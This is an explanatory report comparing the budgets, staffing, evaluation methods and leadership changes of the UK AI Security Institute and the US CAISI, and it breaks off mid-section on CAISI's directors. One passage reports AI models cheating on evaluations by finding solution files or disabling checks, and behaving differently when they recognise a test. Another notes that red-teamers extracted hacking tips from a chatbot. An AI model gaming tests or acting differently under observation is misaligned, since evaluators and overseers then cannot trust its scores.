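# Budgets, staffing and testing coverage at government AI safety institutes

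## What do government AI safety institutes do, and what does a credible test require?

Government AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They report their findings to ministers, security agencies and the companies that built the models, and publish some of them. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The American centre has had three names in three years, and this report uses the second, CAISI, throughout.

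UK AISI has no regulatory power, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). CAISI is not a regulator either, and tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar institutes, according to the same article. Ten members, including Kenya, South Korea and the European Union but not China or India, cooperate through an international network. CAISI founded the network in November 2024, according to NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations*.

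### Origins and changes of name

The British institute dates to 2023, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street. Sunak later told The New York Times that the pace of development had surprised even them. He argued for a public tester because companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". A small government team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, began the work that year under the technology investor Ian Hogarth. In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced its successor, the AI Safety Institute.

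On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In its announcement, reprinted by the defence and aerospace trade association ADS as *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025), the government ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech and added a team on criminal misuse. Kyle said that the institute's work would not otherwise change.

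In the United States, the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute, also in 2023, and leading developers agreed to share details of their models with it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) across the government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). NIST's long-standing topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), carried the new title by the next day. By 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), so the renaming almost certainly happened in the two weeks after the order. The order gives SI the definition that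 US law already had for AI, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, so the new term does not mean a machine cleverer than people.

### The vocabulary of testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In the simplest kind, a tester asks a model a fixed set of questions and counts the right answers. UK AISI's set of biology questions is an example.

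A risk domain is a kind of harm that testers examine separately, such as cyberattack. The domains vary by institute. For UK AISI, the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists cyber security, biology and chemistry assistance, autonomous behaviour, safeguards, and human influence. CAISI's remit, on NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is narrower on dangerous abilities, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It is broader in that CAISI also assesses foreign rivals' systems for hidden backdoors and compares their abilities with those of American systems.

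Safeguard tests differ from the others on the British list because testers attack the protections a developer has put around a model, which provides little evidence of how capable the model is. The New York Times reported that UK AISI's attack team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of what was then the newest ChatGPT model.

A model's first answer is a poor guide to its ability, so testers spend much of their time on elicitation, which means getting the model to show all it can do. A tester might reword an ambiguous instruction, let the model reason for longer, and score it again. *Best Practice* (2026), from the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the usual procedure. The tester divides the questions into three groups. Perhaps two to five questions are for free experiment, and 70 to 80% are for tuning the prompts and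 settings. The tester leaves the remaining 20 to 30% untouched until the final run and reports only the score on those. Without that separation, the prompts come to fit the particular questions, and the score overstates what the model can do. The guidance ranks failing to keep the groups separate among the most common and most serious mistakes in elicitation.

The number of attempts matters as much as the wording. A model with a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Which figure to report depends on the use. Someone who wants a dependable assistant cares about the 20%, while a defender facing a hacker who can keep retrying should look at the 89%.

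Pre-deployment testing takes place before the developer releases a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Mythos, that it withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. CAISI does the same kind of work under agreements with developers, which it extended to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

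The last two terms name the most realistic tests. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model attempts an attack. UK AISI has used a 32-step corporate network attack that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. A human uplift study compares people working with and without an AI model on the same task, for example novices who plan a laboratory procedure with a chatbot or with only an internet search. Researchers usually assign people to the two groups at random, so that the difference between the groups measures what the model adds. That difference can be zero or negative, so Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call "uplift" a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*. The method is still unsettled. CAISI published its first draft guide to such studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments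 until late February.

### What goes into a test

A credible test requires technical staff, subject experts, money, computing power, access to the model and, in some domains, security clearance. An institute can have plenty of one and too little of another.

Besides writing the code, technical staff have to read the records of individual runs, because an average score doesn't show how a model behaved. Models sometimes score well by cheating: they look up the answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment, or switch off the check that would have failed them. Some behave differently when they recognise a test. Where there are too many records to read, the International Network recommends automated scanners, provided that people check a sample of the scanners' results.

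Subject experts write the questions and marking schemes, and take the tests themselves. A model's score of 10% could be weak if specialists get 60%, or alarming if they get 5%. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them, and 12 of the studies had experts in the relevant field on the team.

An institute needs money for both groups and for the participants in trials. CAISI's $10 million a year is about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Computing power also takes money, because every extra attempt and every longer stretch of reasoning adds to the bill. A government can also supply computing power directly, and UK AISI lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing among its resources.

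Access is the input to a credible test that an institute cannot simply buy. Anyone can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal parameters, as CAISI did to assess GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. For a closed model, the tester depends on the developer for access. If the safeguards are on, the model may refuse a question it could have answered, and its score will be the same as if it didn't know the answer. Accounts differ on how much developers let UK AISI see. The institute claims "privileged access to their development approaches", while The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

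Security clearance matters most when testing for weapons risks. To judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker, a tester has to know which steps are hard, and some of that knowledge is classified. UK AISI works with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and with the intelligence agencies.

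### The test-depth scale

An institute can say it tests for biological risk whether it has run a public quiz or a laboratory study with novices. The later sections distinguish such cases by rating each institute in each risk domain on a scale from 0 to 4. The scale is this reference's own, and no institute uses it. Each rating is the highest level the institute's published work reaches in that domain.

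| Level | What the institute has published | Example from chemical and biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | No reported test |
| 1 | Results on public benchmarks | A multiple-choice science quiz that anyone can download |
| 2 | Results on automated tests built for the purpose | A private set of questions on experiment design and laboratory technique |
| 3 | Expert elicitation, with human scores on the same tasks | Specialists draw out and mark a model's laboratory plans, and scientists attempt the same tasks |
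| 4 | Trials with people, or tests in realistic environments | Novices attempt laboratory work with and without a model |

Tests for chemical and biological weapons risk show why the steps matter. A public benchmark costs little to run and is easy for others to repeat, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* offers draft guidance on running one well. But the model may have seen the questions in training, and the best models may all score too near the top for the test to distinguish them. A high score on a science quiz is also weak evidence that a model would help someone build a weapon, since a library holds the same facts.

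Level 2 deals with part of this. UK AISI built its own chemistry and biology question sets, which cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. An institute that writes its own questions can choose ones that test the skills it is concerned about. If it keeps them private, models cannot have memorised the answers.

Level 3 requires human scores for comparison. On those question sets, the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives scores of 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology for people with doctorates or equivalent experience, although elsewhere it puts biology PhD holders at 40 to 50%. Level 3 also requires experts to have worked on drawing out the model's best performance, typically on open-ended tasks such as writing a laboratory protocol or finding out why an experiment failed. These tasks have no answer key, so a specialist has to set the standard.

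An expert's approval of a written plan doesn't show whether a beginner could carry it out, and only level 4 provides direct evidence of that. UK AISI has worked at this level. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus as those with only the internet, and that the institute checked feasibility in a real laboratory. This is strong evidence that the model helps, but weaker evidence of how much danger follows, because a fivefold increase could be from 2% to 10% or from 15% to 75%.

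Trials of this kind are also easy to get wrong. The developer may update the model halfway through, or people in the comparison group may secretly use AI. Samples are often small, with a median of 110 people across the studies that Paskov and colleagues examined. If a trial has 55 people in each group and about half succeed, the 95% margin of error on the difference between groups is roughly 19 percentage points, so the trial could easily miss a moderate effect. A careful level 2 test can therefore be more useful than a careless level 4 trial. The scale ranks how demanding a test is, and the steps between levels are not equal in cost or value.

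Its bigger flaw is that it covers only published work, so it undercounts secret testing. UK AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why CAISI had stopped releasing its reports on particular models, and in November the Associated Press described the centre as no longer publishing its research. The November draft on uplift studies offers guidance on method and contains no findings about any model. Three of the 16 studies covered in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons.

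The undercount is probably worst for chemical and biological weapons, where a detailed result could help an attacker, and for CAISI since the summer of 2026. In those cases, a rating of 0 or 1 is only weak evidence that little testing has taken place.

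## How much money do the UK and US institutes have?

UK AISI has a budget of £66 million a year, not counting the public supercomputers it can use. CAISI has $10 million, not counting a $10 million loan. Depending on what is counted, UK AISI has between four and nine times as much money as CAISI.

### The British budget

In April 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). That sum was not a yearly budget. AISI now puts its funding at £66 million per financial year (April to March). It also says it has "long-term resourcing commitments", but gives no amount.

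DSIT's accounts to Parliament match the £66 million figure. In a memorandum on its spending for 2025–26, DSIT (2026) put the institute's research and development budget at £69.0 million, up £3.0 million from the start of the year, which implies an original allocation of £66 million. Both figures are planned spending. DSIT published the memorandum in February, before the year had ended, and warned that its research table was not a firm spending commitment.

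The same table lists no spending for the institute in 2024–25 because, DSIT says, it "was established at the start of 2025-26". That can't be literally right, since Sunak announced the institute in November 2023. Most likely DSIT paid for it from another budget line until April 2025 and then gave it its own. The apparent rise from zero to £69 million would then be an accounting change, and the table wouldn't show whether the institute's budget has grown.

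Press reports also quote a total of £360 million, but neither the institute's statement nor DSIT's memorandum gives that total or the years it would cover. It is close to the first £100 million plus four years at £66 million (£364 million), but this could be a coincidence. The annual figure of £66 million is safer for comparisons.

The UK institute has more than £15 million in grant funding for outside researchers. It doesn't specify how many years this funding covers or whether it comes out of the £66 million annual budget. If all of it came out of a single year's budget, less than £51 million would remain for the institute's own staff and tests.

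The institute also has priority access to public computing through the national AI Research Resource and the supercomputing programme. It values this access at £1.5 billion, but that is roughly what the machines cost, and other researchers use them too. Converting the figure into an annual subsidy would require knowing how much of the machines' time the institute uses. The access is still valuable because the institute doesn't have to buy that time from a commercial provider.

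### The American budget

Congress funds CAISI through NIST's annual appropriation. CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026 (which began on 1 October 2025), the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

The spending agreement that Congress passed in January 2026 provides "up to $10,000,000" to expand NIST's AI work through CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. It also provides at least $55 million for NIST's "ongoing" AI research and measurement science as a whole. The $55 million pays for AI work across the agency, much of it unrelated to testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, though people often mistake it for CAISI's budget.

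The wording does not make clear whether CAISI's $10 million is part of the $55 million or additional to it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, seems to treat it as part of the $55 million. Its letter to the leaders of the House Appropriations Committee described $55 million for NIST's AI work, "with $10 million allocated to" CAISI (ARI, 2026). Either way, CAISI's $10 million ceiling is 1.2% of the $843.9 million that NIST's laboratory programmes received in fiscal 2026.

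The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology upgrades across the federal government. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that CAISI received $10 million from the fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The money was for building evaluation tools, testing models and their safeguards, and developing best practices. IFP counts half of the loan toward fiscal 2026, which brings its figure for that year to $15 million.

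CAISI has received about $10 million a year for three years, which brings its total through fiscal 2026 to about $40 million including the loan. UK AISI gets more than twice that in one year. If NIST has to repay the loan from its later budgets, the loan is an advance on future funding rather than extra money.

### Both budgets on one basis

The table below converts pounds to dollars at $1.30 per pound and excludes public computing. The years don't line up exactly because the British financial year starts six months before the American one.

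| What is counted | UK AISI, 2025–26 | CAISI, fiscal 2026 | UK budget as a multiple of the US one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic annual budgets | £66m ($86m) | $10m | 8.6 |
| DSIT's revised figure | £69m ($90m) | $10m | 9.0 |
| Half of the American loan included | £66m ($86m) | $15m | 5.7 |
| Half of the loan included, all British grants excluded | £51m ($66m) | $15m | 4.4 |
| All of NIST's AI work, by mistake | £66m ($86m) | $55m | 1.6 |

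The one-to-eight ratio in the Associated Press report carried by ABC News almost certainly compares the basic budgets in the first row. At $1.30 to the pound the ratio is closer to one to nine, but it rounds to one to eight at rates between about $1.14 and $1.28. The ratio includes British grants but excludes the American loan and British computing.

For fiscal 2026, a ratio of about one to six better reflects what each institute could spend on testing. The loan should be counted because it was meant for building and running evaluations. The British grants should probably be counted too, since some of them pay for work the institute would otherwise have to do itself. The last row of the table is an error that makes the gap look close to zero.

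### The $850 million claim

IFP also calculated that if the United States spent the same fraction of its total government budget on its testing centre as the UK does, it would spend $850 million a year.

IFP's figure of $850 million looks too high. The British government spends about £1.3 trillion a year, so UK AISI's £66 million is roughly one pound in every 20,000. The same share of US federal spending, which is about $7 trillion, would be $350 million. This comparison is a little unfair to IFP, because the British total includes schools, police and other services that American states and cities pay for. Adding state and city budgets raises the American total to about $11 trillion and the equivalent share to about $550 million, still well below IFP's figure.

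Scaling the £66 million to federal spending gives $850 million only if British spending is taken as about £540 billion. That is close to what British government departments spend on day-to-day services, which excludes state pensions, most benefits and debt interest. IFP may have compared this narrower total with all US federal spending, which includes pensions and interest. This is a guess, but it would explain the number.

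Even the corrected $350 million is 35 times CAISI's appropriation, so IFP is right that the US government spends far less on testing relative to its size. That may not matter, because a cyberattack evaluation of a new model costs about the same in London as in Washington, and US pension spending doesn't affect how many evaluations the country needs. IFP asks for far less than $850 million. It estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to carry out all its duties, which is almost exactly UK AISI's budget in dollars, or $26 million for a minimal version.

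### The money for fiscal 2027

The Trump administration asked Congress to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from NIST's budget and planning chiefs. CAISI would use the money to lead American testing of commercial AI systems, including for cyber, chemical and biological threats. It would also analyse leading Chinese models and track the general state of AI progress. The administration proposed cutting NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and CAISI was one of the few parts of the agency it wanted to expand.

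NIST's slides give the request as $28 million, while IFP's analysis gives it as $27 million. Both start from a base of $11 million, which is $1 million above the ceiling Congress set for fiscal 2026, but NIST lists an increase of $17 million and IFP lists $16 million. The difference may be an adjustment for pay and prices, which American budget requests usually list separately from new programme money, though neither source confirms this. NIST's own figure is the better one to use, but either is about a third of UK AISI's budget.

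In the report on its spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee (2026) provided "up to $15,000,000" for CAISI, about half of what the administration wanted. It gave no reason for the lower amount. The committee approved the bill on 13 May by 32 votes to 28 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026).

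The $15 million also has to cover a new grant programme for AI chip security, including ways to verify a chip's location. It equals what CAISI had in fiscal 2026 only if half of the loan is counted. After paying for the chip grants, the centre would have less for testing than it had the year before, unless it received other money.

The same report gave NIST several new AI assignments, two of them due within 180 days of the bill becoming law. One is a voluntary framework for managing risks in AI supply chains and checking models, and the other is guidance on the security of open-source models. The committee set aside no separate money for either, and its report links the framework to CAISI's work.

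The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own bill on 12 November. The committee's summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST and names AI among the fields the money should support. It has no figure for CAISI, but an amount for a centre that small would normally be in the longer explanatory statement published with the bill. The figures become final only after the two chambers agree on one bill and the president signs it.

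Fiscal 2027 began on 1 October without such a law. Congress covers these gaps with a continuing resolution, a law that mostly keeps agencies at the previous year's funding. Senate appropriators announced a bipartisan deal on 2 August to extend current funding through 11 December, a week longer than House Republicans had proposed, according to Roll Call's *Senate’s funding patch adds Trump requests but blocks grant rule* (2026). The resolution now in force expires on that date, and negotiators were still at work in November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*.

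Stopgap laws usually contain exceptions for urgent needs. The exceptions Roll Call described in the Senate version included food assistance, disaster relief, Navy shipbuilding and the FBI's preparations for the 2028 Olympics, but not CAISI. The centre is therefore almost certainly spending at the 2026 rate of about $10 million a year. The loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026, so unless some of it was left over, CAISI now has about a third less money than it had a few months ago. This is despite a request from the president's budget office to more than double its funding.

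### Bills to put CAISI into law

Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI, so a commerce secretary could reorganise it again, as Lutnick did in 2025. Two proposals would establish the centre in law, and each would authorise spending up to a stated amount. The centre would still need an appropriation each year to receive any money, and Congress often appropriates less than it has authorised.

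The bill that has advanced further is H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. The bill would also rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The six years of funding would total $120 million, less than UK AISI's budget for a year and a half.

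At the same meeting, Obernolte himself proposed raising the $20 million to $100 million a year, calling the lower figure "insufficient" for the centre's responsibilities, but then withdrew the amendment. In July he told a House hearing that the amount needed would be "closer to $100 million a year".

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, an earlier and broader discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would also authorise $100 million for the centre in each of fiscal years 2027, 2028 and 2029 (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026). The centre's legal basis would expire three years after the act became law unless Congress renewed it.

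The $20 million and the $100 million would fund different institutions. The draft lists 27 duties for the centre. Besides evaluating models, it would license private organisations to audit AI developers and review their reports. Developers would also have to notify it of serious safety incidents. Much of the $100 million would pay for this supervision, so it is not an estimate of what testing costs.

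Unlike the other proposals, the draft would let the centre charge fees to the licensed auditors and to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The fees could not exceed the centre's costs, and it could spend them without waiting for a yearly appropriation. This would protect part of its budget from stopgap laws and low markups, but it would also make the centre depend for money on some of the companies whose models it tests.

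### The arguments over more money

The main argument for a larger budget is that AI is improving quickly. IFP points to Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it says marked a jump in the ability to carry out large cyberattacks without human help. IFP says the government was largely unprepared for them: the White House had to assemble a task force in a hurry, and weeks after Mythos appeared, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. More money alone would not have fixed the access problem. IFP also argues that the administration's $28 million request is already out of date because officials prepared it before either model came out.

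The ARI letter has 26 signatories, including universities, business software companies and AI safety groups, who instead emphasise American competitiveness and public trust. They asked Congress to raise NIST's and CAISI's funding above the 2026 level but named no figure. OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give the centre more money, according to the Associated Press. A company that wants its models to pass official tests has an interest in a tester that works quickly, though that does not make the argument wrong.

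No member of the Science Committee voted against Obernolte's bill, and the committee's senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the $100 million amendment. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also favours more than $20 million, but he objected to the amendment because he wanted to authorise the centre in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". He was presumably concerned that a large sum could lose the bill votes on the House floor.

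The more serious doubt is about how much money is enough. When Obernolte withdrew his amendment, he conceded that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money" the centre needs. IFP's estimates are the most detailed, but IFP is campaigning for the increase. The House appropriators may have chosen $15 million because of the same uncertainty, or just because the budget was tight. They cut NIST's total by more than $500 million, mostly by funding fewer projects that individual members had requested.

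IFP suggests that the administration could act without Congress by moving money within NIST's main research account. It estimates that the account holds about $1.1 billion and that roughly 70% of this is flexible. The flexible amount is probably smaller. The account held $1,080 million in fiscal 2024, according to March slides by Gates and Szakal, but $222.8 million of that was for outside projects that Congress had chosen. Excluding such projects, the 2026 figure is $843.9 million. The 2026 agreement also forbids agencies to shift money between programmes without the appropriations committees' approval, according to Federal Budget IQ, and it caps CAISI at $10 million.

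Other sources of funding avoid that obstacle but provide less money. IFP lists a Commerce Department fund for one-off expenses, worth tens of millions of dollars a year across the whole department, and payments from other agencies for tests CAISI runs for them. IFP regards these agency payments, along with borrowed staff, as stopgaps that could not sustain even a minimal centre. Another bill, the EPIC Act, would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and philanthropists could support NIST's work.

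The administration says publicly that CAISI should have more money. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science and technology adviser, told Obernolte at the July hearing that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources". He explained that people who can test advanced models can earn far more in the private sector, and that the government needs money to recruit them even for a limited tour of duty.

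## How do the UK and US institutes hire and keep technical staff?

UK AISI has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI probably has about 30 to 40 staff in total, including those who don't run tests. Both advertise top salaries of a little under $200,000, so pay scales can't explain the difference in size. UK AISI has funding for more posts, hires foreign nationals for many of them, and helps recruits get security clearance. CAISI hires only US citizens, requires some of them to have top-secret clearance already, and has changed directors twice since April 2026.

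### Headcounts

DSIT (2026) said in its annual report for the year to March 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had grown to over 100 technical staff. AISI's website gives the same figure and lists its policy, operations and strategy teams separately. The New York Times, reporting from the institute in spring 2026, counted roughly 100 employees in all.

If the technical staff alone exceed 100, the newspaper's figure is too low as a total. IFP assumes one leadership or support employee for every six to ten technical ones, which it says is in line with UK AISI's ratio. That would add 10 to 17 people, not counting the policy team, so a total of 115 to 140 seems likely. The newspaper may have rounded, or mistaken the number of technical staff for the total. It may also have left out people on secondment, who work at the institute but are employed by another organisation.

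The best dated figure for CAISI's staffing comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which in July 2026 put the British institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's. CAISI therefore had at most about 38 to 47 people if the British total was 115 to 140, or 33 if it was 100.

CAISI's budget suggests a staff of similar size. IFP puts the full annual cost of one technical employee at about $350,000. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 29 people and $15 million for about 43, with nothing left for computing. This is only a rough check because it omits staff whom other agencies lend without charge.

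The estimate of 30 to 40 is therefore rough. It depends on a ratio from one publication, Transformer, which gave no underlying count, and it covers everyone at the centre, not just technical staff. It may also be out of date, because CAISI has lost people and had stopped hiring by the end of September.

### How the UK institute hires

British departments normally have to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition. This was a problem for an institute trying to hire AI researchers, who usually go from application to first day in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, can exempt an appointment from open competition under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act if the needs of the civil service justify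 it or the appointment is part of a government employment scheme.

UK AISI asked the Commission for an exemption in 2024. DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to start work quickly to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government lacked people with the necessary skills. In return, the institute introduced several technical and behavioural interviews for candidates.

The Commission then piloted Class Approvals, which let the institute appoint a small number of people if the type of role and the way it assessed candidates met the Commission's conditions. Presumably this saved the institute from making a separate case for each person. The Commission monitored the appointments and, once the institute had improved its reporting, expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use. It has since extended the arrangement to other organisations.

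The exemption removes some of the protection that open competition gives the public against favouritism, though the interviews and the Commission's monitoring make up for part of the loss. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves at Pay Band 2 (the civil service grade for directors) and above, but most research posts probably fall below that level. The Commission designed the scheme, and its favourable account gives neither the number of people hired nor the time saved. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, credits the process with letting the institute compete for sought-after specialists, but it is unclear how much the process contributed to the growth to 100 technical staff.

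Section 12 exceptions let departments hire specialists for a fixed period, so these recruits will eventually leave or need another route to stay. Some posts are much shorter. The AI Security Institute has advertised a six-month job for recent master's graduates and early doctoral students on its Human Influence team, which studies how AI changes people's attitudes and behaviour.

Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to the same adverts. Senior leaders can earn more. Pay consists of a base salary plus a "technical allowance". The government contributes 28.97% of the base salary to the researcher's pension but nothing on the allowance, so raising the allowance increases cash pay without increasing the pension bill. The institute sets these salaries outside the civil service's normal pay framework for digital and technology jobs, on the grounds that the posts need deep expertise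 in advanced AI.

The UK institute can consider applicants of any nationality for many posts. Xander Davies, who heads its red team, which attacks the safeguards on AI models, is American. The institute reserves some posts for UK nationals, including two senior engineering jobs on the chemical and biological team. Recruits to those must pass Security Check clearance, which normally requires five years of residence in the UK. Some may also need Developed Vetting, a deeper investigation that typically requires about ten years of residence. Applicants don't need clearance in advance, because the institute sponsors them through the process.

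### How the US centre hires

Most American civil servants are paid on the General Schedule, a scale of 15 grades. NIST has its own pay bands with the same ceiling. In December 2025 CAISI offered an AI research scientist between $120,579 and $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The upper figure was the top of the General Schedule in Washington that year.

At $1.30 to the pound, the top British offer of £145,000 is worth about $188,500, 3% less than the American maximum. The lowest British offer, about $84,500, is well below the bottom of CAISI's range, but that range was for an experienced researcher, and the British one also covers junior staff.

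CAISI needs a special authority to pay more than $195,200. IFP names two options, which are NIST's senior scientific and senior-level posts (ST and SL) and the excepted service, a category of jobs outside the usual competitive hiring rules. IFP thinks CAISI would have to use them for senior researchers and team leaders. Even so, federal pay scales stop at around $250,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with President Trump.

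CAISI can also hire faster through direct-hire authority, which agencies can use where they have a severe shortage of candidates. Applicants for a job NIST advertised on CAISI's Agent Security team send a résumé of no more than two pages, and the human resources office checks whether they meet the minimum requirements. It passes everyone who does to the hiring manager, without ranking them or giving preference to military veterans. Candidates for this job need a year of specialised experience in building AI systems, researching machine learning or finding security flaws, and a doctorate doesn't count towards the minimum requirements.

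NIST can extend the appointment to as long as four years without a new competition. The first year may be a trial period, and the employee loses the job at the end of it unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". This is a risk for someone thinking of leaving a secure job at an AI company.

CAISI hires only US citizens, which rules out foreign researchers, including those already working for American AI companies. Some jobs have also required applicants to already have TS/SCI clearance, which covers top-secret material and restricted intelligence. NIST set this condition for a specialist in cyberattacks, and CAISI set it for the biologist who would lead its chemical and biological evaluations of language models.

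That condition lets a new employee read classified intelligence on the first day. But it limits the search mostly to people who have worked for the military, the intelligence agencies or their contractors, and few AI researchers have. The British institute can choose from a larger pool but has to wait while its recruits go through vetting.

CAISI can also borrow people. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets universities, non-profits and state governments lend staff to federal agencies. Other agencies can send employees on "details", some of them non-reimbursable, so the home agency keeps paying the salary. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* also mentions guest researchers. The Applied Systems team, which measures how AI performs in real workplaces, takes part in a National Academies fellowship programme that accepts applications in February and August.

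These routes matter more now because CAISI has stopped ordinary hiring. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, last updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams: Agent Security, Applied Systems, Chem/Bio, Cyber, Frontier Assessment and Partnerships. None of them was hiring, and NIST gave no reason. The most likely explanation is lack of money, since CAISI was about to begin fiscal 2027 on stopgap funding and without its loan. The absence of a permanent director probably made hiring harder too. The freeze may have begun before 30 September, because NIST was changing "AI" to "SI" across its website that week and the update may reflect only that change.

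### Why people join, and why they leave

Both institutes pay far less than the companies whose models they test. Many UK AISI staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages, according to The New York Times. The top British offer is less than a tenth of a $2 million annual package. The America First Policy Institute says US federal pay is a fraction of what companies offer even "median AI talent".

Joining can also mean giving up investments. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the British institute and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic. After joining, he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by spring 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion. An early stake would have grown by less than this 225-fold increase, because new shares dilute old ones, but Hogarth still gave up a very large gain. He told The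 New York Times that the choice was "expensive" but right.

CAISI's recruits must file a confidential report on their finances within 30 days of starting and again every year. People with shares in AI companies probably face a choice like Hogarth's.

Those who join give reasons other than money. Some describe the work as a government "tour of duty". Davies, who chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after Harvard, told the newspaper that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". In its job adverts, the institute promotes its direct lines to the prime minister's office and its work with the leading developers. The claim about the prime minister's office has some support, since Leung is both the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser.

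Low pay hasn't prevented CAISI from finding good people either. Transformer reported that many regard its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and named Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and became CAISI's head of AI safety. Low pay seems to limit how many people can afford to come, although the number of funded posts probably limits CAISI more.

Much less is known about why people leave. Both institutes hire some staff on fixed terms, which guarantees some departures. They must keep recruiting to stay the same size, so a long hiring freeze would shrink CAISI even if nobody resigned. The best-documented departures are those of CAISI's directors, and neither public account mentions pay.

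### CAISI's changes of director

In 2024 the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, had a leadership team of at least seven. BABL AI's *New Leadership Team Announced for U.S. AI Safety Institute* listed Elizabeth Kelly as director, Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, Christiano as head of AI safety, and four others in charge of strategy, operations, international work and advice. Christiano was still there in July 2026, but someone else was director. ABC News reported in November 2026 that the centre had "experienced departures", but did not say how many.

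In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run the centre, and then dropped him. Accounts differ. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) relayed reports that officials had pushed him out after four days in the job. Mitchell's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reported the department's account that it selected someone else while Burns was still completing new-employee paperwork. Transformer wrote that the White House had stepped in to remove him, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

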